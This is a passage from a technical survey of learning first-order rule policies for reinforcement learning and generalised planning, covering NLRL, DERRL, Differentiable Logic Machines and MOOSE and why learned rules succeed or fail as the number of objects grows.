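On UNSTACK, the network could now take apart a tower of seven blocks, three more than before, but not a new arrangement of two columns of two. On STACK and ON, it handled the swaps but still failed almost completely with a fifth block. So more blocks do seem to cause trouble for this kind of network, though less consistently than Jiang and Luo's table suggests.

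The rerun also confirms that NLRL's rules carry over to seven blocks, with returns between 0.005 and 0.037 below the original ones. Ma and colleagues' own system searches for chains of relations that link one object to another, without using rule templates. With seven blocks it did better than NLRL on STACK (0.826) and worse on ON (0.798), and took less than a quarter of NLRL's computing time.

In another experiment, Jiang and Luo test new starting positions separately from larger problems. The task is cliff-walking, in which an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The objects are numbers for the rows and columns, so a larger grid has more objects. In a windy version, the agent has a 10% chance of moving down whichever action it chooses.

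From three new starting positions, the network trained with wind earned returns of 0.836, 0.919 and 0.859, close to the optimal 0.837, 0.920 and 0.868 and better than the rules in all three cases. On 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids, however, its returns were −1.110 and −1.161. The rules earned 0.345 and 0.506 there, well below the optimal 0.748 and 0.716 but far better than the network.

In the calm version, the network earned −1.122 on the 7 × 7 grid, almost exactly the return for following its old six-move route, which ends in the cliff on a wider grid. The rules earned 0.824 out of a possible 0.840 because under them the agent moves down when it reaches the last column, whatever its number. The designers had supplied "last" as a predicate, a hint much like the "above" predicate given to early relational learners.

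### The case missing from the STACK rules

NLRL's results on STACK were more erratic than on the other block tasks. The system had learned these rules, shown with their weights:

- pred1(X,Y) if on(X,Z), top(Y): 0.964
- pred2(X) if on(X,Y), isFloor(Y): 0.970
- pred3(X) if on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X): 0.960
- pred4(X,Y) if pred2(X), pred1(Y,X): 0.923
- move(X,Y) if pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y): 0.903

The first predicate combines two unrelated facts, that X is a block and that Y is clear. The second is true of blocks that stand on the floor. The third is true of clear blocks that sit on other blocks, and the fourth is true when X is a clear block on the floor. The policy takes a clear block from the floor and puts it on top of a column at least two blocks high.

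Jiang and Luo admit that these rules give no move when all the blocks are on the floor, because there is no column yet, or when no clear block stands on the floor. In either situation, the policy has to move at random until a rule applies.

Every STACK attempt in the table starts with all the blocks on the floor, so the policy always begins in the gap. Starting there wastes fewer steps as blocks are added, because a larger share of the possible actions put one block on another and so start a column. With four blocks, 12 of the 25 actions start a column, and with seven blocks, 42 of the 64 do. A policy that chooses uniformly wastes about one step on average with four blocks and half a step with seven.

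The other situation gets worse with more blocks. When all the blocks are in two columns, each at least two high, only four actions change anything, since each top block can go to the floor or onto the other column. That is 4 out of 25 actions with four blocks and 4 out of 64 with seven. The chance of making 40 choices in a row that change nothing is about 0.1% with four blocks and 8% with seven. Even an action that changes something may be the wrong one, such as moving a block from a column of five onto a column of two.

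A policy that starts with every block on the floor can still end up with two columns. When six of seven blocks are in a column and the other is on the floor, the rule weights multiply to 0.72 for the correct move, so the policy acts at random about 28% of the time. One of those random actions moves the top block of the column onto the block on the floor, which leaves columns of five and two.

The spread of the returns is consistent with this. On STACK, the standard deviation is 0.033 with four blocks and 0.032 with five, but 0.169 with six and 0.179 with seven. On UNSTACK and ON it never exceeds 0.02. A failed attempt has a return of −0.98 instead of about 0.85, so four or five failures in 500 attempts would be enough to produce the larger spread on STACK with six or seven blocks. The gap is the most obvious cause of such failures, though the averages can't prove it. When Jiang and Luo started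 STACK from two columns of two, which puts the policy directly into the gap, the standard deviation was 0.064, about twice as high as in training. In Ma and colleagues' rerun, the standard deviation also rose with the number of blocks, from 0.046 with four to 0.134 with seven, but it didn't jump suddenly at six.

### Weights for conditions instead of whole rules

NLRL has to list every rule it might learn. The 24 candidate atoms in Hazra and De Raedt's blocks world can form 276 pairs of conditions, and allowing three conditions would add 2,024 triples. Their system, Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning (DERRL), avoids this list by weighting each condition separately. For each rule, a small network outputs the probability that each candidate atom is one of its conditions. DERRL samples conditions using these probabilities during training, and afterwards keeps those with a probability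 above 0.5.

To find the value of a rule, the program adds the weights of the conditions that are true, subtracts one less than the total number of conditions, and replaces a negative result with 0. If the three conditions of the unstacking rule each have a weight of 0.9 and all are true, the value is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. If one is false, the result is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so the value is 0. This is a form of fuzzy conjunction, which extends "and" to values between 0 and 1.

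An action may satisfy a rule through several groundings, and the program uses the best one. If an action has two rules, the program uses the one with the higher value. It then converts the values of all actions into probabilities with a softmax, which has a drawback when there are many actions. Training uses policy gradient, as in NLRL.

Payani and Fekri also give each condition a weight, but they combine the conditions by multiplying. A condition with truth value x and weight m contributes the factor 1 − m(1 − x). With a weight of 0 the factor is always 1, so the condition has no effect, and with a weight of 1 the factor is x. When they want a readable rule, they add a penalty proportional to m(1 − m), which is highest at m = 0.5 and so pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

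DERRL also uses semantic constraints, which people write for each domain. One of the six for the blocks world rules out X being on Y while Y is on X. If the network gives those two atoms probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the program adds a penalty based on their product, 0.56, so the network learns not to put both in the same rule. Hazra and De Raedt found that without such constraints, learning was slower and the rules contained redundant conditions.

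They trained DERRL with three blocks and the goal of putting a on b, and compared it with NLRL, a graph neural network and a feed-forward network. They also used three other settings:

- In the key task, an agent must find the key that matches the colour of a door.
- In the grid task, it must reach a target while avoiding obstacles.
- In the traffic task, each junction controls its own lights, and the reward is the negative length of the queue, so 0 is the best possible score.

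The table gives average rewards over 50 attempts across three runs.

| Test | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Feed-forward network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| New arrangement | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| Changed number of blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Changed number of stacks | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
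| New goal | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Keys and doors, training | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| More keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 obstacles, training | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 3 or 4 obstacles | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| 5 junctions, training | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.54 |
| 8 junctions | −1.02 | −1.28 | −1.45 | −1.75 | −2.17 |

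DERRL did best in every test with a changed number of objects. The differences in the blocks world are large, but the smaller ones, such as 0.70 against 0.55 with additional obstacles, are less certain because there were three runs and the table gives no standard deviations. The blocks problems also seem to have been fairly short, since a return of 0.92 corresponds to about four moves at a penalty of 0.02 per move.

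The graph network did no better than random play when the number of blocks changed, even though it accepts any number of objects. Other graph networks may do better, and this one did well in an arithmetic game in which an agent adds or subtracts the numbers in a stack to reach a target. Trained on stacks of two numbers and tested on stacks of three to five, the graph network scored 0.95, against 0.98 for DERRL, 0.95 for NLRL and 0.54 for the feed-forward network.

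The traffic test is easier than it looks, because adding junctions hardly changes the decision at each one. DERRL's rule gives a green light to the busiest lane, which the simulator identifies for each junction. Queues grew for every policy, including the random one, and DERRL's were about half as long as the random policy's in both networks.

### Why NLRL did worse in the second comparison

NLRL's score of 0.51 with a changed number of blocks is hard to reconcile with its 0.844 on ON with seven blocks in Jiang and Luo's experiments. Hazra and De Raedt print the rules that NLRL learned in their version, including "move(X,Y) if top(X), goal_on(X,Y)". This rule doesn't check that Y is clear, so if c is on b and a is on c, it selects moving a onto b, which is impossible. They report that the policy fails when b is below a. This failure doesn't depend on the number of blocks, and NLRL's score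 had already dropped to 0.70 on new arrangements of three blocks.

Jiang and Luo's tests could not have exposed this flaw. In all their ON problems, the blocks start in a single tower with block a at the bottom. Once a policy has unstacked the blocks above a, they are all on the floor and clear, including b. A rule that lacks the condition would therefore pass every test up to seven blocks, and would also pass with more blocks if it had enough time.

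Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, used a different learner and obtained a rule with the same omission. The rule allows any clear block to move to the floor or to its goal position, unless it is already there, without checking whether the goal position is covered. Their policy chooses at random among the allowed moves. If it chooses to put block a on block b while b is covered, nothing happens, and it can choose another move next time. The omission wastes some moves but doesn't have to stop the policy from reaching the goal.

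### Tests with fifty objects

Seven blocks is a small test, since Yoon, Fern and Givan's rules had already generalised from six blocks to 20 in 2002. One reason the tests are small is that NLRL needs a lot of memory. It stores a table of groundings for every candidate rule, and a rule with three variables has 125 groundings with five objects and 125,000 with 50.

Zimmer and colleagues tested their Differentiable Logic Machine (DLM) with 10 and 50 objects. DLM is a layered network in which each unit combines two predicates from the previous layer with "and" or "or". Weights determine which predicates are selected. Training gradually shifts almost all the weight in each selection to one predicate. DLM then keeps only that predicate, which turns the network into an ordinary logic program.

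On a sorting task, DLM's rules worked for lists of 10 and 50 elements. NLRL solved 97% of the problems with 10 elements and ran out of memory with 50. On a harder task, finding the shortest path through a graph, the best rules from an extended version of DLM solved 73% of problems with 10 nodes and 24% with 50. A version that never turned its weights into definite rules solved every problem at both sizes. These results are from the best training runs.

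The hardest task was a blocks world that *Neural Logic Machines* (2019) had introduced. The policy takes two arrangements of blocks as input and has to make one match the other. With 50 blocks and a floor in each arrangement, there are 102 objects. DLM couldn't learn definite rules for this task by trial and error. It succeeded only when it imitated a policy that already worked, and then it needed a stack of four networks with eight layers each.

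Zimmer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the order of the training problems. On the harder tasks, DLM has to start with small problems, as the early relational learners did. If it settles on definite rules for a few objects, those rules probably won't work for more, and by then they are hard to change. In a softmax, the gradient for a weight w is proportional to w(1 − w), so it is about 250 times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.5. If the weights stay soft until the end of training, DLM ends up with a policy that works but is hard to convert into rules.

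Zimmer and colleagues also tested the rule learner behind Payani and Fekri's system, but they used it to classify the nodes of a graph rather than to choose actions. On a task that involves counting the edges that leave a node, it was right 83% of the time with 10 nodes and 8% with 50. They had to choose the learner's settings themselves, and other settings might have done better.

Beretta and colleagues tried to reduce what people must supply by building a system that generates candidate rules from the states of the environment instead of from templates. It failed on all three block tasks because the floor connects every block to every other, which made the rules too large. In 2023 they added a way to recognise repeated patterns, such as a column of blocks, and reported that the system could then handle these tasks. On the calm cliff-walking task, the pre-2023 system's return fell from 0.674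 in training to 0.520 on the 7 × 7 grid, where NLRL earned 0.824.

Some recent work pursues size generalisation in other ways. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) still uses policy gradients but trains graph networks instead of rules. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) keeps first-order rules but derives them from demonstrations by goal regression. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses rules to describe agents already trained in a small simulated warehouse. Of those rules, the ones for loading were the most reliable in larger and more difficult warehouses.

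## When is a learned set of rules guaranteed to work for any number of objects?

Only a proof can show that rules work for any number of objects, because every set of tests has a largest problem. Gretton and Thiébaux's policies worked at every problem size when the goal was to get at least one box to Sydney, but not when the goal was to get every box there, because more boxes required more steps.

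Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, avoid this problem by splitting up the goal. Delivering a hundred packages may take 400 actions, but the next delivery never takes more than a few. Their program, MOOSE, learns rules that make one goal fact true at a time, and applies them until all of them are true. They prove that, under certain conditions, a finite set of training problems is enough for MOOSE to solve problems of every size.

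### Turning one plan into rules

MOOSE requires a full description of each action: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In Chen and colleagues' running example, a robot carries things from place to place:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(X,Y) | atRobot(X) | atRobot(Y) | atRobot(X) |
| pickUp(O,X) | atRobot(X), at(O,X), handFree | holding(O) | at(O,X), handFree |
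| putDown(O,X) | atRobot(X), holding(O) | at(O,X), handFree | holding(O) |

The robot and a dog are in the kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. An ordinary planner first finds the shortest plan, which has four actions: go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go back to the kitchen, and put the cake down.

MOOSE then works backwards through the plan by goal regression, to find the least that must hold for the remaining actions to achieve the goal. To regress a set of facts g through an action a, it takes out the facts that a adds and puts in the preconditions of a:

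regr(g,a) = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

This works only if a adds at least one fact in g and deletes none of them. The last action, putDown(cake,kitchen), adds at(cake,kitchen), so MOOSE replaces that fact with the action's preconditions, atRobot(kitchen) and holding(cake). Repeating the step for the other three actions gives these conditions:

| Actions left | What must be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | atRobot(kitchen), holding(cake) |
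| 2 | atRobot(backyard), holding(cake) |
| 3 | atRobot(backyard), at(cake,backyard), handFree |
| 4 | atRobot(kitchen), at(cake,backyard), handFree |

The dog isn't in any of these conditions, because no action in the plan depends on it. The same plan would work with fifty dogs in the kitchen.

Next, MOOSE lifts each row into a rule by replacing the cake, the backyard and the kitchen with variables, here O, X and Y. The rows for two and four remaining actions become:

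- move(X,Y), putDown(O,Y) if atRobot(X), holding(O), goal_at(O,Y)
- move(Y,X), pickUp(O,X), move(X,Y), putDown(O,Y) if atRobot(Y), at(O,X), handFree, goal_at(O,Y)

Here goal_at(O,Y) means that the goal requires O to be at Y and that O isn't there yet. A MOOSE rule can prescribe a sequence of actions, and the policy carries out the whole sequence before selecting another rule.

MOOSE ranks the rules by the number of actions left, and the policy uses the applicable rule with the fewest. For example, if the robot is already in the kitchen with the cake, it puts the cake down. The ranking also makes up for the lack of an Object Identity assumption. MOOSE allows two variables to stand for the same object, so the two-action rule could send the robot from the kitchen to the kitchen, but the policy uses the one-action rule instead because it also applies in that state and ranks higher.

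When a training problem has several goal facts, MOOSE puts them in a random order, plans for one, carries out that plan, and plans for the next from the resulting state. By default it tries up to three orders for each problem. To apply the rules to a new problem, it treats the current facts as a database and each rule as a query. It stops when every goal fact is true, and reports failure if no rule applies or a state repeats.

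Unlike Gretton and Thiébaux's learner, MOOSE regresses particular facts through plans that have already solved an example, and introduces variables only at the end.

### A gap that more objects would not reveal

With the four rules from the cake problem, a robot that starts in the kitchen with an empty hand can bring any number of items there. Each delivery ends with the robot back in the kitchen with its hand empty, so it can begin the next one.

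But if the robot starts in the garage, no rule applies and the policy stops. In the training problem, the robot happened to start at the cake's destination, so lifting gave both places the same variable, Y. Starting the robot in the garage during training would have produced a better four-action rule:

- move(Z,X), pickUp(O,X), move(X,Y), putDown(O,Y) if atRobot(Z), at(O,X), handFree, goal_at(O,Y)

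Z and Y may be the same place, so this rule also covers the original problem. This rule and the three shorter ones solve every delivery problem in which the robot starts empty-handed, with any number of items and places. Training on the right single problem can therefore be enough.

### When goals are independent

Rules for single goal facts may not be enough if achieving one fact undoes another. Chen and colleagues make this precise with a greedy procedure. It takes the goal facts in some order and, for each one, finds and carries out a shortest plan that makes the fact true from the current state. A problem has true goal independence if this procedure solves it for every order of the goal facts. It has true goal independence with bound C if, in addition, each of the shortest plans has at most C actions.

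The delivery problems qualify with C = 4 if the robot starts with an empty hand, because each delivery then takes at most four actions and leaves all other items where they were.

Many blocks-world problems don't qualify. The classic example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Block c is on a, block b is on the floor, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. Both orders fail:

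- If the procedure starts with a on b, it puts c on the floor and a on b. It then has to take a off b to move b onto c.
- If it starts with b on c, it moves b straight away, which leaves a at the bottom of a three-block tower. It then has to take b off c to free a.

The shortest solution moves c to the floor, then b onto c, then a onto b. The first move is a step towards getting a onto b, but the policy has to put b on c before it moves a.

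MOOSE could still solve this problem, because its policy returns to goal facts that have become false. If it has learned rules for all the states involved, it would first put b on c, since that takes only one move. It would then take the tower apart and put a on b (three moves), put a on the floor and b on c (two moves), and put a back on b (one move). This takes seven moves instead of three. Without goal independence, however, this kind of repair is not guaranteed to end.

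The bound C is a more serious obstacle in the blocks world. If a and b are at the bottom of separate towers of 50 blocks, putting a on b takes 99 moves, so MOOSE would need a rule with 99 actions. Taller towers would need longer rules, so no value of C covers every blocks-world problem, even when the goal is a single fact.

Yet some policies solve every blocks-world problem, as Ståhlberg and colleagues point out. So although MOOSE's guarantee depends on goal independence with a bound, a good policy can exist without that condition.

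Chen and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition, which keeps independence but doesn't limit the difficulty of each goal fact. This condition doesn't make planning any easier. For example, the only goal in the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour is to get one car out, so the order of goals can't matter. But deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

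If a program can find a shortest plan for each goal in polynomial time, and the goals can be achieved in any order, it can solve the whole problem in polynomial time. If only some orders work, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues show this with a journey on which the traveller must visit every place exactly once. Each step is easy, but a wrong turn can cut off places the traveller hasn't reached yet.

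### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers problems with any number of objects, provided they share the same predicates and actions and have true goal independence with bound C. Chen and colleagues prove that a training set exists from which MOOSE learns sound and complete rules for all of these problems. Sound means that every plan the rules produce is valid, and complete means that they produce a plan whenever one exists.

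Goal independence reduces the proof to problems with one goal fact. One goal fact and a plan of at most C actions can involve only a limited number of objects, and regression leaves out all the others. In the cake example, each fact and action has at most two arguments, so a goal fact and four actions involve at most ten objects.

The names of the objects don't matter either. Bringing a book from the attic to the study requires the same rule as bringing a cake from the backyard to the kitchen. If we count such cases as one, there are finitely many combinations of a goal fact and a short plan, so a finite training set can include an example of each. The rules that MOOSE lifts from these examples then cover every state in which a goal fact is still false.

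The proof also gives an upper limit on how many training problems this takes. Let A be the number of action types and P the number of predicates. Let N be the largest number of arguments of any action, and M the largest number of arguments of any predicate. If the action descriptions name no particular objects, the limit is

P × M^M × Σ (A × (kN + M)^N)^k, summed over k from 0 to C

The part before the sum counts the possible goal facts, and the part inside it counts the plans with k actions. In the cake example, A is 3, P and C are 4, and N and M are 2, so the limit is about 130 billion training problems. The single problem with the robot in the garage gives all the rules needed for deliveries.

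*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, whose robotic system BISON reuses the method, contains a similar theorem with a similar limit. According to the paper, the limit differs from practice because one lifted rule usually covers many of the cases in the count. Chen and colleagues still suspect that the exponential growth may be unavoidable in the worst case, because a related form of generalised planning is EXPTIME-complete.

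The theorem shows that a sufficient training set exists, but users can't use it to check whether their own set is sufficient. Someone who trained MOOSE on the original cake problem would get no warning about the garage. Users also need to know that every problem they will face has goal independence, and that the same bound C applies to all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest a learner that chooses its own training problems as a useful next step.

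Researchers often add training problems until the policy stops failing. The solver in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) learns a policy from the smallest problem on a list, then tests it on the next one. Whenever the policy fails, the solver adds that problem to the training set and learns again. This keeps the training set small, but it can't detect failures that occur only on problems outside the list.

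*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) gives a more general test. A policy solves a class of problems if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic. Roughly, it must always give an action until the goal is reached, never enter a dead end, and never return to an earlier state. The original cake rules aren't closed, because they give no action when the robot is in the garage. Nobody can check these conditions state by state when the number of objects is unlimited, but it may be possible to prove them. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues obtained machine-checked proofs of completeness for programs in 12 of 13 planning domains.

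### How often the condition holds

To find out how common independent goals are, Chen and colleagues ran the greedy procedure on 38 domains from the International Planning Competitions of 1998 to 2023. They tried one random order of the goal facts for each problem, with limits of two hours and 8 gigabytes of memory. The procedure returned an output for 1,184 problems, and 590 of these outputs (49.8%) were valid plans. Every output was valid in 13 domains, and none was valid in 11 others, including the blocks world, where all 35 failed.

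The figure of 13 domains may be too high, because a single random order can't show that all orders work, and the procedure often ran out of time or memory on the harder problems. In the hiking domain, it finished only 3 of 20 problems, all with valid plans. The overall rate also depends heavily on Miconic, a domain about passengers in a lift, which supplied 150 of the 590 valid plans.

### From 11 objects to 1,950

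Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on eight domains where finding a plan is easy but finding the shortest one is hard. Each domain had 90 test problems, and they repeated the training five times. They compared MOOSE with LAMA, a general-purpose planner that solves each problem from scratch, and with a sketch learner by Drexler, Seipp and Geffner. A sketch is a set of rules that divides a problem into subproblems that a limited search can solve. All three systems had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each test problem.

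The table gives results for seven of the domains. The sketch learner's results are from the setting that solved the most problems overall. Fractions are averages over the training runs.

| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in tests | MOOSE | LAMA | Sketch learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 27 | 853 | 90 | 49 | 0 |
| Ferry | 8 | 1,461 | 90 | 69 | 67 |
| Logistics | 29 | 1,260 | 89.6 | 77 | 0 |
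| Miconic | 11 | 1,950 | 90 | 77 | 72.6 |
| Rovers | 36 | 596 | 90 | 66 | 0 |
| Satellite | 43 | 402 | 90 | 89 | 29.2 |
| Transport | 17 | 354 | 90 | 66 | 63 |

In the eighth domain, Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. MOOSE solved all 90 problems there, LAMA 65 and the sketch learner 50.8. Over all eight domains, MOOSE solved 719.6 of the 720 problems, LAMA 558 and the sketch learner 282.6. MOOSE also solved all 360 problems in four domains with numerical quantities, where the best competing planner solved 262.

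These increases are much larger than the one from 6 to 20 blocks in Yoon, Fern and Givan's experiments. LAMA was not trained on small problems, so the comparison shows how much the learned rules help in these domains, not that MOOSE is a better general-purpose planner. The sketch learner was trained on small problems, but it found no rules for Barman, Logistics or Rovers within 12 hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

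The shorter conference version, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), reports that MOOSE took between 9 seconds and 9 minutes to learn its rules and used less than 200 megabytes of memory. The sketch learner was faster in some of the simpler domains, taking 1 second on Miconic where MOOSE took 12. MOOSE learned an average of 4 rules for Gripper, 5 each for Ferry and Transport, and 167 for Barman.

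MOOSE failed only in Logistics, where two of the five training runs produced rules that failed on one problem each. The cause could be a missing rule, since the random order of the goals can lead to different rules in each run, or it could be the time limit.

MOOSE can succeed without true goal independence, as it does in Barman and Satellite. In the competition versions of these domains, the greedy procedure gave invalid results for 23 of 39 Barman problems and 15 of 30 Satellite problems, yet MOOSE solved all 90 tests in both. This is probably because its policy goes back to goal facts it has undone, whereas the greedy procedure plans for each fact only once.

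### Longer plans and longer routes

The theorem does not guarantee short plans. MOOSE found better plans than LAMA in five domains and worse ones in Gripper, Logistics and Satellite. The robot in Gripper has two hands, but a rule for a single goal fact uses only one. Moving each ball then takes four actions: pick it up, change rooms, put it down and go back. Carrying two balls at once takes six actions, or three per ball.

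When Chen and colleagues regressed pairs of goal facts instead of single ones, the total length of the Gripper plans fell by a quarter, from 70,800 actions to 53,100. Plans became shorter in every domain except Barman, where they were 2% longer. But the number of rules rose from 4 to 10 in Gripper and from 88 to 2,450 in Rovers, and in some domains planning took more than ten times as long.

The rules can also speed up a planner that always looks for a shortest plan. Chen and colleagues restricted the planner SymK to actions that some MOOSE rule starts with. SymK then solved about 183 of 240 problems, compared with 154 without the rules and 140 for Scorpion, the best stand-alone optimal planner in the 2023 competition.

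However, the restriction can rule out the shortest plan. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, each of two goal facts is two actions away. The greedy procedure needs four actions to achieve both, but another plan needs only three. A second theorem excludes such cases by requiring at least one order of the goal facts in which shortest plans for the individual facts can be joined into a shortest plan for the whole problem.

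The success on large problems also depends on a change to two domains, Rovers and Transport. Chen and colleagues removed path-finding from them, so a vehicle doesn't have to work out a route through intermediate places. With a road map, a truck might have to pass through twenty places to reach a package, and more on a larger map, so no fixed C would be enough. The greedy procedure finished 26 of the original Transport problems and produced a valid plan for each, so the order of deliveries isn't the difficulty. A rule for routes of any length would need to express that a chain of roads connects two places, and Chen and colleagues leave such relations to future work.

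Relations of this kind are derived facts, which are defined in terms of other facts. They make regression harder because an action can change them indirectly. For example, closing one road may cut off several towns. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) developed an approximate form of regression that handles derived facts. It produces conditions that are sufficient for a plan to work but may be stricter than necessary. Little and Muise used it to monitor plans during execution, not to learn rules. Their method replaces each derived fact with basic facts that made it true in one particular state. For a route of three roads, it would list those three roads, and lifting that list would give a rule for three-road routes only.

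## Why do rule policies fail as objects are added?

Adding objects can make a rule policy fail even when there is only one goal fact, so goals cannot undo one another. Some failures come from limits on what the rules can express, as when the three-road rule fails on longer routes. Others come from the training problems, the weights or the computing time.

### Rules with a fixed reach

To clear block b, a policy has to find the clear block somewhere above it and move that block to the floor. A learner that has seen only three-block towers might define "above" like this:

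- above(X,Y) if on(X,Y)
- above(X,Y) if on(X,Z), on(Z,Y)

These rules cover distances of one and two links, the only ones possible with three blocks. If b is at the bottom of a five-block tower, the only clear block is four links above it. That block has to move first, but no rule covers a distance of four links, so the policy can't make the first move.

Replacing the second rule with "above(X,Y) if on(X,Z), above(Z,Y)" fixes this. The new rule is recursive because it uses the predicate it defines. Together with the first rule, it computes the transitive closure of "on", a relation that holds between two objects whenever a chain of "on" links of any length joins them. *Inductive logic programming at 30* makes the same comparison for routes through a graph. A recursive definition covers routes of every length with two rules, while a non-recursive one needs four rules to cover routes of up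 to four edges, and most systems would need examples of each length to learn those four.

A learner trained only on three-block towers has no reason to prefer a recursive definition of "above" to a non-recursive one. Both definitions have two rules and three conditions, and they agree on every example. With a four-block tower, the non-recursive definition would need a third rule, so the recursive one would be shorter.

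Many inductive logic programming (ILP) systems can't learn recursive rules, or can learn them only in a limited form. A common method builds one rule from each example, so it needs one example for the base case and another for the recursive case. Newer systems such as Metagol and Popper can learn recursive programs from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. Fern and colleagues' rule language has a built-in operator for transitive closure, the asterisk, so the learner doesn't need to learn a recursive rule for it.

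Recursion also needs enough reasoning steps. NLRL applies its rules a fixed number of times, and each step takes the recursive definition one link further. The top of a 100-block tower is 99 links above the bottom, so the program would need 99 steps to relate the two. The rule "above(X,Y) if above(X,Z), above(Z,Y)" would need only eight, because it doubles the reach at each step after the first.

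### Decisions that depend on a count

Suppose a hospital closes a ward to visitors when more than 30% of the patients have flu. On a full ten-bed ward, this means at least four patients, so a learner can state the condition exactly with the rule "close the ward if flu(A), flu(B), flu(C), flu(D)", provided different variables stand for different patients. On a full hundred-bed ward, the correct threshold is 31 patients, but the rule still closes the ward at four.

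In *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, Koponen (2025) uses flu as an example of a probability that depends on a proportion. A randomly chosen person is more likely to have flu when over 30% of the population is ill than when under 1% is.

Recursion doesn't help here, because the patients have no order for a rule to follow. Rules with at most v variables each can't distinguish a group of v interchangeable patients from a group of v + 1. Towers are easier, because a recursive rule can compare the heights of two towers by going down both together, one block at a time.

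The usual fix is to give the learner the count as a predicate. Jiang and Luo note that earlier relational learners received such predicates, including one that counts blocks. In DERRL's traffic task, the simulator identified the busiest lane, so the rules did not have to count. Graph neural networks can do some counting by adding up messages, though two-variable logic limits what they can express.

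### Patterns that hold only in small problems

In the DoorKey task, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door of the same colour and walk to a goal square. Suppose every training grid has one key, which always fits the door. The rule "pick up X if X is a key and you are carrying nothing" works every time. If a larger grid has four keys of different colours and the policy chooses among them at random, it picks the right one a quarter of the time. After a wrong choice the agent is carrying something, so the rule never applies again.

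The missing condition is that the key must match the door, but the learner has no reason to add it based on the training grids. A preference for short rules also makes the learner less likely to add it. Most ILP systems choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the training examples equally well, assuming that it will make fewer errors on new examples. *Inductive logic programming at 30* cites 1999 work by Domingos showing that this assumption, taken literally, is false.

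A single grid with two keys might expose the mistake, and so might a grid of the original size with one key that doesn't fit. A million more grids with one matching key wouldn't. The training problems therefore have to break the pattern of one matching key per grid, but they don't have to be large.

Numerical patterns can mislead in the same way. *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling* (Poole, Buchman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of two curves that a learner might fit to data from populations of up to 50. Each curve applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−x) to a quadratic in the population size n to produce a probability. The quadratics are 0.01n² − n + 16 and −0.01n² − 0.2n + 8.

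Up to n = 50, the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.025. Both start near 1, fall to one half at n = 20 and are near 0 by n = 50. After that, the second stays near 0, while the first rises, passing one half again at n = 80 and reaching almost 1 at n = 100. A modeller can produce a curve like the first by accident, because a rule with two variables that range over the same population has n² groundings.

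### Good moves lost among many actions

NLRL turns the values of its actions into probabilities by dividing each value by their total, if that total is at least 1. The number of possible actions grows with the square of the number of objects, so small values for wrong actions can add up to a large total.

Suppose the right action has a value of 0.9 and every other action has a value of 0.005. These numbers are invented, but weights that stop just short of 0 and 1 can produce similar values. The table gives the probability of the right action. The last row uses a softmax, as DERRL does, which makes the probability of an action with value v proportional to e^(cv). In that row, c is 5 (also invented), the right action has a value of exactly 1, and the others have a value of exactly 0.

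| | 4 blocks | 7 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 25 | 64 | 1,681 |
| Dividing by the total | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Softmax | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Even when the rules are perfect, the softmax reduces the probability of choosing the right action because it also gives some probability to actions with a value of 0. With 40 blocks, the policy would need about ten attempts for each right move, even if the wrong moves did no harm.

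Taking the highest-valued action removes this kind of dilution, since 0.9 is larger than 0.005 however many actions there are. The learner still needs some random actions during training to discover which moves earn rewards. A policy that never acts at random can also get stuck where random moves would have got it out, as in the case that NLRL's STACK rules don't cover.

The value of the right action can also fall as objects are added. If both rules for "above" have a weight of 0.95, each link in a tower multiplies the value by 0.95. A block ten links above b then gets a value of 0.60, and a block 50 links above gets 0.08. A wrong action with a value of 0.1 would have a higher value than a right action that depends on the 0.08, so choosing the action with the highest value wouldn't help. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 after training would solve both problems, if the rounded rules still work.

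### Weights that change their meaning

Some systems calculate probabilities from weighted rules by adding up the weights of all the groundings that hold and applying the sigmoid function to the total. More objects mean more groundings, so the total can change even when all the proportions stay the same.

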